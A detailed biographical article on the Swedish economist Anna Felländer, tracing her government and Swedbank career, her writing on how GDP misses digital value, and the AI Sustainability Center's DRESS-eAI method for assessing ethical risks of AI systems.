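# Anna Felländer: from Swedbank chief economist to AI governance entrepreneur

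## Who is Anna Felländer, and what did she do before founding an AI company?

Anna Felländer is a Swedish economist and a co-founder of Asenion, an AI governance company. Since May 2026 the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), a network of investors, executives and start-up founders, has presented her as head of its European arm, the title it used in the press release announcing its expansion (EAIGG, 2026).

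Felländer's later work links AI governance, negative externalities and the EU AI Act. AI governance means the rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how it builds and uses AI. A negative externality is a cost that an activity puts on people outside the transaction, as pollution does. The Org's *Anna Felländer*, a company-style profile, describes bias, discrimination and lost autonomy as the "digital pollution" of AI, for which nobody was holding technology companies to account. The EU AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, is meant to do so, but it is arriving more slowly than planned. In *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, Bartoletti (2026) urged companies in October to build governance that outlasts the law's shifting deadlines.

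Felländer worked in macroeconomics before she started the AI Sustainability Center in 2018. She spent almost nine years in the Swedish government and almost six at Swedbank, one of the country's largest retail banks. Most of the dates come from her 2020 *Curriculum Vitae*, which is the only source for several of her posts.

### Education and government, to 2010

Felländer studied political science at Flagler College in St. Augustine, Florida, with a focus on international relations, and then earned a master's degree in economics at the Stockholm School of Economics. The master's is the only degree she lists, and for Flagler she gives only her subject. An author note in an official report on the website of Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, likewise says that she studied international relations in the United States and has a master's from Stockholm.

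She also worked as an economic reporter at Dagens Nyheter, a Stockholm daily newspaper. Her CV lists this under "Other", with the UN headquarters in New York, the World Food Programme in Rome, the Swedish Red Cross and Stockholm's county council, and gives no dates for any of them. Her dated jobs run without a gap from January 2002 until she left Swedbank, so the newspaper work probably came earlier.

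From January 2002 to November 2010 she worked for the government. She was a macroeconomic analyst at the Ministry of Finance, in its economic affairs and international affairs departments. She also served in the Crisis Management Coordination Secretariat of the Prime Minister's Office, either after her time at the ministry or between her posts there, since she gives dates only for the whole period. She gives her title at the secretariat as "Chief Macroeconomic and Financial Market Analyst", while The Org lists it as "Head of Financial Analysis". Swedbank (2013), introducing her as its new chief economist, wrote only that she was part of the secretariat during the financial crisis.

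As its name suggests, the secretariat coordinated the government's handling of crises. None of her biographies covers what it did when the 2008 crisis reached Sweden's banks, or what her analysis was used for. According to The Org, she learned there that combining disciplines can uncover patterns that traditional statistics miss. This reads like a founder's later account of where her company's method came from, and it is weak evidence about what happened in 2008.

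Accounts also differ on how long Felländer worked in government. Swedbank said she spent eight years at the Ministry of Finance. *Anna Felländer*, a short biography on the Norwegian media site Kampanje, gives ten years in government, and a page with the same title from the shipping company Wallenius Wilhelmsen gives more than ten. By her own dates, her government employment lasted eight years and ten months. The larger figures may include her later work as an adviser, which brings the total to about eleven years.

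### Swedbank, 2010 to 2016

Felländer joined Swedbank in November 2010 and held five posts there in under six years. She began as a client executive in the bank relations unit, then became a senior analyst covering currencies and bonds, and later head of macro research. In May 2013 the chief economist, Cecilia Skingsley, left to become a deputy governor of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, and Felländer stood in for her. Swedbank gave her the job permanently on 14 November 2013.

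A bank's chief economist forecasts growth, inflation and interest rates, explains the outlook to customers, and speaks publicly for the bank about the economy, but doesn't set lending terms or manage the bank's money. Michael Wolf, then Swedbank's chief executive, described Felländer's task as continuing the bank's habit of "reaching out in issues that affect our clients", backed by analysis. The head of research, Angelique Angervall, stressed that the analysis should be independent. Independence matters because a retail bank has money at stake in the interest rates and household debts its economists comment on.

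It is hard to tell what Felländer herself thought about Swedish interest rates, debt or growth. Her CV lists no publications with titles about Swedish monetary policy or household debt. The closest are a 2014 piece on inclusive growth in Europe and a 2016 set of ten policy proposals for getting Europe out of its crisis. Most of her other writing from her years at the bank is about digitalisation. The bank's published forecasts cover Swedish policy, but they give the bank's view and do not attribute any judgement to her.

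On 21 January 2014, two months into Felländer's appointment, Swedbank (2014) forecast that the Swedish economy would recover that year and slow down in 2015. It expected economic policy to tighten and higher interest rates to squeeze household demand. Its tone had changed by 26 August, when Swedbank (2014) called the global economy "once again shaky", judged continued stimulus necessary and listed political uncertainty in Sweden among its outlook's themes.

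In a talk at a finance seminar in Luleå in October 2015, her colleague Knut Hallberg described the Riksbank as stimulating the economy while household debt rose, and called this a delicate balancing act (Hallberg, 2015, *Swedbank Economic Outlook*). The talk's title referred to both a strong Swedish economy and a negative interest rate. The January 2014 forecast had therefore been wrong about interest rates, which fell below zero instead of rising, and about the economy, which was strong in the year when it was supposed to slow. How much of that forecast was Felländer's own work is unknown, so it is weak evidence of her judgement.

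Felländer's time as chief economist ended on 14 December 2015, when Swedbank gave the post to Anna Breman with immediate effect. Felländer had held the title for exactly 25 months, after about six months as acting chief economist. Breman had been a senior economist at Swedbank since 2013 and had a doctorate from the Stockholm School of Economics. Swedbank's announcement, *Anna Breman* (2015), does not mention Felländer or give a reason for the change.

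She stayed at the bank until September 2016 under a new title, "Digital and Futuring Economist". Her CV gives no start date for this post, but it was probably December 2015, given Breman's appointment. *Anna Felländer new Visiting Fellow* (2017), from the Swedish House of Finance, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, also uses this title for her previous job. Her CV's 2016 publications include a text on prosperity beyond GDP in *Det datadrivna samhället* ("The data-driven society"). That report was the first of four themed reports collected in December 2016 in Digitaliseringskommissionen's *Digitaliseringens effekter på individ och samhälle* (2016), an official report on how digitalisation affects individuals and society.

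### Adviser to government and business, 2015 to 2019

While still chief economist at Swedbank, Felländer advised the government as an expert on the Digitalisation Commission, a temporary inquiry into Sweden's digital policy. The commission's report *Digitaliseringens transformerande kraft* (Regeringen, 2015) records that she was among the new experts when the government replaced the previous ones on 25 March 2015. She took on more advisory posts after leaving the bank.

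| Post | Dates | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, Digitalisation Commission | from 25 March 2015 | Regeringen |
| Senior adviser, Boston Consulting Group | October 2016 to January 2019 | Felländer |
| Adviser on digitalisation to the Swedish government | March 2017 to July 2019 | Felländer |
| Visiting fellow, Swedish House of Finance | announced 10 May 2017 | Swedish House of Finance |
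| Affiliated faculty, KTH Royal Institute of Technology | July 2017 to July 2019 | Felländer |
| Expert, Delegation for Circular Economy | July 2018 to July 2019 | Felländer |
| Expert, government taxi inquiry | no dates given | Felländer |

Between July 2018 and January 2019 she held at least four of these posts at once while getting a company started, so they can't all have been full-time. Her CV doesn't describe her work at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, or what she contributed on taxis or the circular economy (an economy that keeps materials in use through repair, reuse and recycling). She calls herself a "digital economist" who wants to bridge the gaps between large organisations, academia, politics and technology start-ups, and the range of posts fits that.

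The government post matters most for her later standing as a policy adviser, but it is also the vaguest, since "Advisor on Digitalisation to the Swedish Government" could describe many arrangements. The obvious candidate is the Digitalisation Council, which the government set up on 9 March 2017, the month her post began. According to Finansdepartementet's *Fortsatt arbete för Digitaliseringsrådet* (2023), a later decision to extend the council's life, the government reorganised it on 27 June 2019, days before July, when her post ended. But Felländer doesn't name the council in her CV, and the government's decisions about it name no members, so membership is only a likely reading of her CV. It would also be a separate appointment from the 2015 one, since the commission and the council were different bodies.

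If she did sit on the council, she had access to a minister but no power to make decisions. The minister responsible for digitalisation chaired it and the telecoms regulator provided its secretariat, according to Infrastrukturdepartementet's *Uppdrag att utvärdera Digitaliseringsrådet samt undersöka möjliga former för analys och genomförande* (2019). Its task was to help the government coordinate and carry out its digital policy, whose official goal was to make Sweden the best in the world at using the opportunities of digitalisation. It did this by analysing and evaluating the government's work, following developments elsewhere, consulting other bodies and proposing measures.

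Erik Ottoson, a member of parliament for the opposition Moderate Party, doubted early on that this was enough. In March 2017, he asked the minister, Peter Eriksson, what powers the council would have to influence decisions (Ottoson, 2017, *Digitaliseringsrådets befogenheter*). In May, he asked whether Eriksson meant to strengthen the council's ability to produce concrete policy proposals, and complained that Sweden had fallen behind other countries on AI (Ottoson, 2017, *Digitaliseringsrådet*).

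Some decisions did follow from the council's meetings. In a parliamentary answer of 7 February 2018, Eriksson (2018) named three that resulted from its discussions of digital skills and inclusion:

- a grant for activities that help people take part in digital life
- a preliminary study of "internet representatives" in health and social care
- a user council to improve participation for people with disabilities

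These measures are modest, and a minister who chairs a council has good reason to credit it. Statskontoret, the agency that evaluates public administration for the government, concluded that the council had improved the government's ability to carry out and develop its digital policy. According to Finansdepartementet, the 2019 reorganisation placed the council inside the Government Offices with an explicitly advisory role.

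### Board seats

Felländer's CV lists board seats at the Swedish Transport Agency, the brewer Spendrups, WisprGroup, the Council for Retail Trade, the Swedish House of Finance and Näringspolitiskt Forum. It gives no dates and doesn't separate current seats from past ones, so it can be used only as a list of boards on which she had served by 2020. In May 2017 the Swedish House of Finance announced her only as a visiting fellow, but she may have joined its board at another time.

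The 2020 list omits Wallenius Wilhelmsen, a shipping company that carries cars and other vehicles, although the CV is on the company's own website. The company's page about Felländer lists her as a board member, so she most likely joined around the time of the CV or later. It is unclear whether she still has the seat. The page is undated, but its text appears to be older because it describes her as founder and president of anch.AI, the name her company used before it became part of Asenion.

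### KTH and the missing job title

The post closest to her later AI work was at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, but her biographies conflict with her CV on when she started. Her CV lists her as "Affiliated Faculty" from July 2017 to July 2019. Women in Tech's *Anna Felländer*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference in Stockholm, dates the start of her multidisciplinary research on responsible AI at KTH, as an affiliated researcher, to 2016. Informa Connect's *Anna Felländer*, for an event in June 2025, repeats the sentence almost word for word, so the two count as one source.

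The CV's dates deserve more weight because they include months and were written down within about a year of the post's end. The two versions may also describe different things, with informal contact in 2016 coming before a formal affiliation the next summer. All the accounts use "affiliated" rather than "adjunct", which is a distinct kind of appointment at a Swedish university. The safest description is "affiliated with KTH from July 2017 to July 2019", though it rests on her own word because none of these accounts comes from KTH.

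The 2016 date also leads to confusion about her roles at Swedbank. Women in Tech describes her as the bank's chief economist until the KTH research began, and Kampanje treats "digital economist" and "chief economist" as one role. Both omit the nine months or so when Breman was chief economist and Felländer worked only on digitalisation at the bank, which makes it look as though she left the chief economist job to study AI. By her own dates, she had already turned to digitalisation while running Swedbank's forecasts, and had published on it as early as 2014.

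## What did she argue about the digital economy, and how did that lead to AI?

Felländer argued that the digital economy creates value that prices and official statistics miss, but also threatens routine jobs. She made this argument as Swedbank's chief economist in *Diginomics* (2014), an article she wrote with Anna Breman, the colleague who later succeeded her. They compared digitalisation to the steam engine and electrification, which lifted productivity to a new level. They mentioned AI only in passing, as something that could make factory robots more advanced.

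### Falling costs and low inflation

The article starts from marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Developing a digital product can cost a lot, but another copy costs almost nothing to make or send. As marginal costs fall towards zero, supply and competition grow. New firms can sell abroad from their first day, and platforms match buyers with sellers without a middleman. Netflix competes with the local video shop. This pushes prices down, except for things that nobody can copy. Musicians earn less from recordings and more from concerts, and Swedish theatre ticket prices had risen 7.6% in a year.

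In 2014 this offered a possible explanation for Sweden's low inflation. In March, the inflation measure that holds mortgage rates fixed had fallen to zero, its lowest since the series began in 1988, and in July consumer prices were no higher than a year earlier. Breman and Felländer attributed this partly to cheaper food and energy worldwide and to the spare capacity left by the financial crisis, and suggested that digitalisation could be another factor.

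To gauge its importance, they sorted the 360 items in the consumer price basket into three groups. They called an item directly affected if people both buy and use it digitally, and indirectly affected if households commonly compare prices and shop for it online. Then they repeated the exercise for the next ten years.

| Group | Example | Items in 2014 | Items expected within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
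| Directly affected | streamed music | 3 | 10 |
| Indirectly affected | computers | 113 | 148 |
| Not affected | childcare fees | 244 | 202 |

Breman and Felländer estimated that about 30% of the basket, weighted by household spending, was affected, and that a further 7% would be affected within ten years. The share of items affected would rise faster, from 32% to 44%, so the newly affected items were mostly ones on which households spend relatively little.

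The two economists used their own judgement to sort items by whether digitalisation affected them, so the results don't show how much prices fell. A computer counts as affected whether online shopping made it 1% or 30% cheaper. Calculating the effect on inflation would require an estimate of what each item would have cost without digitalisation, which the article doesn't provide.

### The free call that lowers GDP

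Breman and Felländer's best-known examples are free services that replace paid ones, such as a Skype call instead of a paid phone call. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures output largely by what people pay for it, so it leaves out the value of the free call and no longer includes the money once spent on the paid one.

Suppose a caller values a call at 15 kronor and pays 10. The 10 kronor count toward GDP, and the other 5 are consumer surplus, the value a buyer gets from a good beyond the price paid. If the call becomes free, the surplus rises to 15 kronor and measured GDP falls by 10.

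The fall in GDP depends on everything else staying equal, a condition Breman and Felländer stated. If the caller spends the saved 10 kronor on coffee, GDP need not fall. The caller gains more than society does, because the phone company loses 10 kronor in revenue. Society gains any saving in the real cost of carrying the call, plus the value of any extra calls people make because calling is free.

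Streamed music raises a similar problem. Statistics Sweden can record when more people subscribe or subscriptions cost more, but it struggles to record when subscribers listen to more songs. It only partly adjusts the subscription price for growth in the catalogue.

Breman and Felländer hypothesised from these examples that official figures understate productivity. They used this hypothesis to challenge Robert Gordon, an American economist who had argued that the gains from information technology were running out. The hypothesis might also explain part of the inflation puzzle. Swedish wages were rising faster than prices while measured productivity was weak, which should have raised the labour cost of each unit produced and pushed prices up. If productivity was higher than measured, this cost pressure was lower.

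That step works for gains inside firms, such as better logistics, but less well for free services, because the money a caller saves by using Skype does not help an employer pay wages.

Many national accountants reject the wider complaint because, in their view, GDP measures transactions and was never meant to measure welfare. Earlier inventions also gave people benefits that GDP left out, so missing consumer surplus can explain a slowdown only if it has grown faster than before. The Skype example shows that there is a gap but doesn't show that it is widening.

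### Jobs, inequality and the proposed remedies

Falling costs help consumers but also threaten workers whose tasks software can take over. Breman and Felländer cited a forecast from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research that digital technology could replace 53% of Swedish occupations within twenty years. The American figure, from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, was 47%. Routine jobs in retail and administration were most at risk, along with some highly skilled ones.

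The main objection to such forecasts is that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. A machine that can do the work must also be cheaper than the worker, and new tasks appear. Like the price basket, the 53% therefore measures exposure and is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs. The twenty years run until 2034, so it is too early to judge the forecast in full.

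On inequality, Breman and Felländer relied heavily on *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. It argues that digital technology favours educated workers over less educated ones and owners of capital over employees, and that it gives a few "superstars" an outsized share. Swedish unemployment fitted the claim about education, at about 5% among people with higher education and about 20% among those who had not finished upper secondary school.

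Wages fitted less well. In the United States, real pay for white men with only a high school diploma had fallen 8% since 1980. Among Swedish men, pay rose 55% for the most educated between 1980 and 2010, but also rose 40% for those with less than nine years of school.

In the article, Breman and Felländer proposed education, innovation and labour immigration as remedies. Education would move workers towards jobs that technology complements, and new firms would replace the jobs that disappear. Immigration, which they called an unused potential, would ease the shortage of skilled workers. These proposals gave a general direction for policy, without costs or targets.

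### From hidden gains to risks for individuals

Felländer took the argument further in a chapter for *Om Sverige i framtiden* (2015), an anthology the Digitalisation Commission published in the government's series of official reports (SOU). *Diginomics* had offered a hypothesis about productivity, but in this chapter she wrote that she wanted to claim the opposite of Gordon's view. She added the example of Waze, a free app that drivers use to share traffic information. It saves them time, which GDP has never included, and petrol, which GDP includes when they buy it.

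In the chapter, she also argued that digitalisation makes cities more important and a housing shortage more expensive, because skilled workers are more productive near one another. She cited a Swedbank estimate that the shortage would cost Stockholm an average of just over 20 billion kronor a year in lost growth over twenty years. Swedbank sells mortgages, so it has an interest in more home building. She recommended lower taxes on labour and a search for new tax bases, and expected redistribution to matter more as income gaps widened.

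Her interest in platforms led to *Sharing economy* (2015), a separate report she wrote with Ingram Bogusz and Teigland, two researchers at the Stockholm School of Economics. In the sharing economy, people use digital platforms to rent out, sell or lend things and services that would otherwise go unused. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *The Sharing Economy is focus in new report by SSE researchers*, the three saw large potential for work, production and collaboration. They judged Sweden well placed to benefit, but thought it could do more to help.

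The report's subtitle is *Embracing change with caution*, and Felländer's anthology chapter gives the main reason for caution. When a platform replaces a traditional middleman, risk moves from the middleman to the individual. More people also become self-employed, and rules for employees may not protect them. She called for flexible regulation that protects consumers and workers. This argument is closer to her later work on AI than the Skype example is, because it concerns risks that a digital business may pass on to its users or workers.

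She returned to measurement in 2016 with the economist Stefan Fölster and Claire Ingram, one of her co-authors on the sharing economy. Their chapter on prosperity beyond GDP, which Digitaliseringskommissionen published in its collection of themed reports, covers quality improvements and time savings that GDP understates, gives worked examples of uncounted digital prosperity, and discusses new tools for macroeconomics. The commission took no position on the articles and left each author responsible for the conclusions, so her contributions are evidence of her own views, not of Swedish policy.

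In 2017 she applied the idea to banking, the industry she had just left. Felländer lists a working paper about "non-measured consumer surplus in banking" for Entreprenörskapsforum, a Swedish research foundation on entrepreneurship. For example, if a customer would pay 50 kronor a month for an app that the bank provides free, the surplus is 50 kronor a month. But banks earn money from the gap between lending and deposit rates, and national accounts include an estimate of that income, so GDP already includes part of the value of "free" banking services.

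Measuring the rest requires finding out what people would pay. Erik Brynjolfsson later worked on this problem too. *The Digital Economy, GDP and Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2018) derives terms for what new and free goods add to welfare, and a lower bound on the part that current accounts miss.

### The turn to AI

AI was still a minor theme in Felländer's writing at the start of 2018, the year she co-founded her AI company. She wrote the closing chapter of Andersson, Movin and colleagues' *Managing Digital Transformation* (2018) with Robin Teigland and Claire Ingram Bogusz. The chapter's opening is mostly about crowdsourcing and platforms, and it introduces AI as one of several emerging technologies, alongside blockchains, 3D printing and virtual reality.

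Felländer described her move to AI only briefly in her 2020 CV, writing that organisations in the "AI-era" must change in a sustainable and responsible way, "where trust is the new currency". She did not write in the CV that her work on GDP led her to AI. She had already published a chapter on the importance of trust in a digitalised Europe in 2017.

That link is an inference, but a reasonable one. Consumer surplus is a benefit that GDP leaves out. Her later comparison of AI harm to pollution rests on the idea of a negative externality, which is a cost that market prices leave out. Neither appears in a company's accounts, though the surplus goes to the buyer and the externality falls on outsiders.

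### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

The clearest link between Felländer's work on the digital economy and AI is a paper in *Nature Communications* that she wrote with nine others. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) examined how AI could affect the UN's 17 goals for 2030 and their 169 targets. They found evidence that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets are in both groups. For example, AI can help locate poverty using satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications that jobs require and leave poor people further behind.

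The authors were also the experts. As they explained in *Using the Sustainable Development Goals to understand and guide AI*, they matched topics to expertise and recruited through their networks. The team's preprint, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019), describes the procedure:

1. One or more main contributors searched the literature on a goal and judged whether it showed AI helping or hindering each target.
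2. For some goals, additional contributors added references and discussed the result with them.
3. A reviewer who had not taken part in the first analysis challenged it, and the group met regularly for about six months until it reached consensus.

Felländer was a joint main contributor on the goals on decent work and growth, responsible consumption, and partnerships. She also contributed on inequality and reviewed the goal on peace and institutions. Ricardo Vinuesa and Francesco Fuso Nerini conceived and designed the study, so its method is not hers, although it resembles the price basket in *Diginomics*. Both involve sorting a long list by judgement and counting the items affected.

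The counts have the same weakness as the basket. They show whether a link exists but not how strong it is, and a single published study was enough to establish one. When Vinuesa and colleagues weighted the evidence by how well it suited each question, the shares fell to 71% for targets that AI could help and 23% for those it could hinder.

In the preprint, Vinuesa and colleagues warned that self-interest probably leads AI researchers and companies to publish positive results, and that harms can take longer to discover. The larger drop for harms therefore doesn't mean that harms are rarer. Many of the favourable studies also came from laboratories, small datasets or prototypes. The figures of 134 and 59 are best read as a record of what researchers had looked at by 2019, not as a finding that AI does more good than harm.

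Felländer's economics is easiest to recognise in the passages on inequality. The paper cites Brynjolfsson and McAfee for the claim that technology rewards the educated and shifts income from workers to owners, an argument she and Breman had also taken from them in 2014. Her role on the goal for decent work makes her a likely source of it, though the paper does not attribute passages to individual authors. The paper's remedy goes beyond the education and innovation proposed in *Diginomics*. It says governments need regulatory oversight of AI and must first understand the technology well enough to regulate it well.

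Felländer also co-wrote a follow-up study, cited in *The Sustainable Development Goals and Aerospace Engineering* (2022), which moved from the targets to the indicators that track them. A later systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, looked only at uses that people had taken up. It linked 44.4% of them directly to industry, innovation and infrastructure, and none to ending poverty, clean water or affordable energy. The 2020 paper had found that AI could help with every target under those last three goals.

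## What was the AI Sustainability Center, and how did its risk assessment work?

The AI Sustainability Center was a Stockholm company that helped organisations find and reduce the ethical risks of their AI systems and ran research with Swedish universities. It started in 2018, when Vinnova, Sweden's state innovation agency, gave Felländer's own firm a small grant of SEK 480,000 to review research on the ethical and social effects of AI and develop a framework that organisations could use. According to Vinnova's *AI Ethics and Sustainability*, by January 2019 the project had produced a framework and a center in which to test it.

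The center called its approach "Sustainable AI". Larsson, Anneroth and colleagues (2019) defined this in *Sustainable AI* as giving AI's effects on people and society, good and bad, at least as much weight as commercial benefits or efficiency gains. The definition doesn't mention energy use or emissions.

The founding partners included the telecoms company Telia, Microsoft, the investment firm Atomico and the media group Bonnier, as Telecom Drive's *Telia Company Establishes AI Sustainability Center in Stockholm* reported. KTH's project page, *AI Sustainability Center (AISC)*, which names Felländer as principal investigator, also lists Google Sweden, the law firm Cirio, the cities of Stockholm and Malmö, and four universities. Felländer advised another member, Sana Labs, a start-up that makes AI for individualised learning.

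Early sources name two founders. Larsson and colleagues wrote that Elaine Weidman Grunewald and Felländer established the center. Weidman Grunewald had been chief sustainability and public affairs officer at the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson, according to Women in Tech's *Elaine Weidman Grünewald*. Vinnova's *Nordic Innovation Summit*, a project page from May 2019, calls her a co-founder. Felländer called herself "Co-founder and CEO" in the CV printed in Wallenius Wilhelmsen's *Recommendations by the nomination committee 2020* (2020).

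Epicenter's *AI Sustainability Center* (August 2021), a promotional article from the center's workspace provider, names Felländer alone as founder and Christer Forsberg Philip as chief executive. It doesn't mention Weidman Grunewald, and the reason is unknown. The earlier account, which names two founders, is better supported because it is older and the center itself published it.

### The main grant and the 2019 report

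Vinnova gave the center a much larger grant, SEK 10 million, for May 2019 to May 2021. In Vinnova's *Framework for Sustainable AI*, the project members reported that they had tested the framework on about 70% of their partners, built a database of the results and supplied parts of the framework to the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI. They wrote that the partners had "thus avoided pitfalls", but did not say how many partners there were or give an example of a harm avoided. Vinnova notes that its editors did not review the text.

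The claim about the EU is plausible, because Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University who worked with the center, sat on the expert group. But the group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, before the grant began, so any input during the grant period must have gone into its later work.

The AI Sustainability Center (2019) published its first report that month, on 9 April, under the Swedish title *Hållbar AI*. Larsson and colleagues reviewed research on bias, accountability, malicious use and transparency, and looked more closely at healthcare, telecoms and digital platforms. One of their examples was COMPAS, American software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk.

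Larsson and colleagues concluded in their review that researchers and developers had not done enough to build ethical, social and legal questions into AI systems or to test for them. They called for more focused work on regulation, research across disciplines, and a better understanding of what makes people trust AI. Felländer and her co-authors later drew on the review to argue that most existing work dealt with technical risks, so they would concentrate on the organisations that use AI.

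### Risks, pitfalls and fundamentals

The framework became DRESS-eAI, short for Data-driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI. Felländer developed it with Heintz, Jonathan Rebane, Stefan Larsson and Mattias Wiggberg. They first described it in a preprint (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2021) and then in *Achieving a Data-Driven Risk Assessment Methodology for Ethical AI*, published in *Digital Society* (Felländer, Rebane and colleagues, 2022). Its stated aim is to detect "negative externalities" that would infringe people's rights, which supports the link between Felländer's economics and her work on AI.

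The method separates the harm an AI system may do from the cause of that harm. It covers eight harms, which are listed as "risks" and tied to human rights.

| Risk | How an AI system can cause it |
|---|---|
| Privacy intrusion | It uses personal data without regard for consent, the law or people's interests |
| Amplified discrimination | It causes or worsens unequal treatment of protected groups |
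| Violation of autonomy | It manipulates people's choices without their consent |
| Social exclusion and segregation | It unfairly denies people resources, rights or a part in normal life |
| Harm to safety | It physically hurts someone because an organisation negligently used underdeveloped AI |
| Harm to information security | It exposes private data to unauthorised access |
| Misinformation and disinformation | It spreads false and harmful information |
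| Prevention of access to public service | It contributes to denying people public assistance |

The reasons are four "pitfalls", or root causes of unintended harm:

- **Misuse or overuse of data:** the system is too intrusive, or people use it for something its makers did not intend.
- **Bias of the creator:** developers build in their own values, knowingly or not, or don't understand how the system will work on a larger scale.
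- **Immature data and AI:** the developers have trained the system too little, or on unrepresentative data.
- **Data bias:** the data does not reflect reality, or does not reflect the "preferred reality".

The last two overlap, since unrepresentative data fits both. "Preferred reality" also means that accurate data can count as biased. If a company has mostly hired men as engineers, a model trained on its records may learn to favour men even if the records are correct. A statistical test can't determine which reality the company prefers, so someone has to decide.

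To prevent pitfalls, an organisation must meet four conditions, or "fundamentals". Accountability means that it answers for its decisions, and governance means that it sets policies and checks that people follow them. Transparency means that people can trace how a system reached a decision and what caused any harm. Explainability means that the people affected can understand the decision in non-technical terms. A log that only engineers can read could therefore make a system transparent without making it explainable.

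The pitfalls and fundamentals came from round tables, panels and seminars that began in 2018 and ran for several years. The participant list adds up to 103 experts from 18 organisations, including Ericsson, Human Rights Watch and the Swedish Tax Agency. Researchers analysed notes from the discussions and sent them to 20 "independent" expert groups from the same organisations. Several of those organisations, such as Telia and Microsoft, were also partners of the center, so the groups were only loosely independent.

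The page about the first Vinnova project, last updated on 8 January 2019, lists the same four pitfalls in almost the same words. The later discussions did not change the list, though they may have improved the definitions.

### From a survey answer to a countermeasure

DRESS-eAI has six phases, modelled on ISO 31000:2009, an international standard for risk management:

1. **Phase A, scoping:** the team describes the AI system, its purpose and the people it affects. Surveys record the organisation's size, sector and readiness for high-risk AI.
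2. **Phase B, risk scanning:** staff in different roles answer a survey of more than 150 questions with "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no".
3. **Phase C, risk assessment:** a workshop turns the weak points into risk scenarios and ranks them by likelihood and severity.
4. **Phase D, mitigation:** the team chooses countermeasures and gives each scenario an owner.
5. **Phase E, stakeholder engagement:** the team collects feedback from people whom the risks and countermeasures affect, and may revise the plan.
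6. **Phase F, review:** the team repeats the scan and recommends further changes.

The survey covers technical, legal, risk, compliance, communications, sustainability, business and HR roles. Each question is tagged with a fundamental, a pitfall and the role that should answer it. Risk scenarios and countermeasures are also tagged with a fundamental and a pitfall, plus at least one of the eight risks. These shared tags let the center search its database for links between weaknesses, scenarios and countermeasures. A separate "gap analysis" compares the answers with the organisation's own AI principles to show where practice falls short.

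One question is whether the team has tested the model's results for fairness between affected groups, for example by comparing error rates. Its tags are governance, data bias and technical. Felländer and colleagues don't follow a single question through all the phases, but a made-up case shows how their rules work.

Suppose a model predicts which job seekers will soon find work, and the technical team answers "no". In phase C, workshop participants might describe a scenario in which the model underestimates foreign-born women's chances and an employment office gives them the wrong support. The scenario would carry the tags governance, data bias and amplified discrimination.

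In phase D, the team could decide to compare error rates before release and make the head of data science responsible. Suppose the test covers 100 foreign-born women and 100 other people, all of whom found work. If the model had wrongly predicted failure for 30 of the women and 10 of the others, the error rates would be 30% and 10%, and the team would have to change the model or limit its use. In phase F, the technical team could answer "yes" to the original question.

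That "yes" would mean only that someone had run the test. The model could still make three times as many errors for foreign-born women. One stated limit of DRESS-eAI is that it does not itself measure bias in a model or its training data. It also does not establish whether a system fully complies with the EU AI Act.

The wording of the questions mattered too. The survey first asked, "Do you have an automated process for data validation?" The authors intended "yes" to indicate a weakness, because automated checks without human oversight can let biased data through. Respondents misread the question, so the authors added "with human oversight", which made "yes" the reassuring answer. Scores from before and after the change are hard to compare. The authors also don't explain how much "not sure" or "in progress" counts towards a result.

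### Two case studies

Felländer and colleagues tested the method on two AI systems without naming the organisations behind them. The first used deep learning to profile job seekers on 64 features, drawing on data about education, language proficiency and the labour market. It predicted how far each person was from getting a job, and fixed rules then placed people in three categories. A caseworker could change the category. Felländer and colleagues wrote in the preprint, but not in the journal version, that this power depended on the outcome of the profiling.

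The early worry was that the system might discriminate against groups such as foreign-born women. The assessment found that the main risks were data bias and bias of the creator, along with weak accountability and governance. The team prioritised nine risk scenarios that it judged both likely and severe. It changed the caseworkers' interface to prevent misuse of the results, wrote statements of the system's purpose and introduced methods for explaining its output. The organisation also set up a permanent ethical AI group.

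These measures don't match the original worry very well. A better interface may stop a caseworker from misreading a prediction, but it doesn't make the prediction fairer. The paper gives no error rates for foreign-born women, before or after the measures, and reports that the organisation still needed an approach to fairness for future systems. It nevertheless reports that the organisation could now scale up the system, which would harm more people if the predictions were still biased.

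The second system was only an idea when the assessment began. It would use information about the person and the transaction to select online marketplace transactions for review as possible tax fraud. It would run inside the marketplaces' computer systems. The assessment found that the organisation lacked an ethical AI strategy, clear accountability and the ability to monitor AI systems. A year later it had an ethics policy and a plan to set up a steering committee.

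This is a more natural use of the method, because an organisation can fix its governance before it builds anything. But the outcome is a policy and a plan, and the paper doesn't report whether the detector went into use or wrongly flagged anyone. The Swedish Tax Agency took part in the expert discussions, but it isn't necessarily the organisation in this case.

The cases also changed the method. After the first, the survey gained a "business owner" role, because many risks came from how the business unit used the system. After the second, it separated questions about the organisation from questions about a particular system.

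### The Public Employment Service

The center also announced a three-year partnership with Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish Public Employment Service, to apply its framework to the agency's use of AI. In the agency's undated press release, chief information officer Filippa Jennersjö named bias, privacy and transparency as open questions. Felländer praised the agency for being proactive and said being a first mover would be crucial to keeping public trust.

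The agency's profiling of job seekers resembles the first case study, but neither the press release nor the paper connects them. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, an independent study of how the agency explains its decisions, describes a neural network that uses 26 personal variables and data about the job seeker's postal area. The agency trained it on 1.1 million profiles collected over ten years. The difference from the case study's 64 features doesn't rule out a connection, because one variable can become several features in a model.

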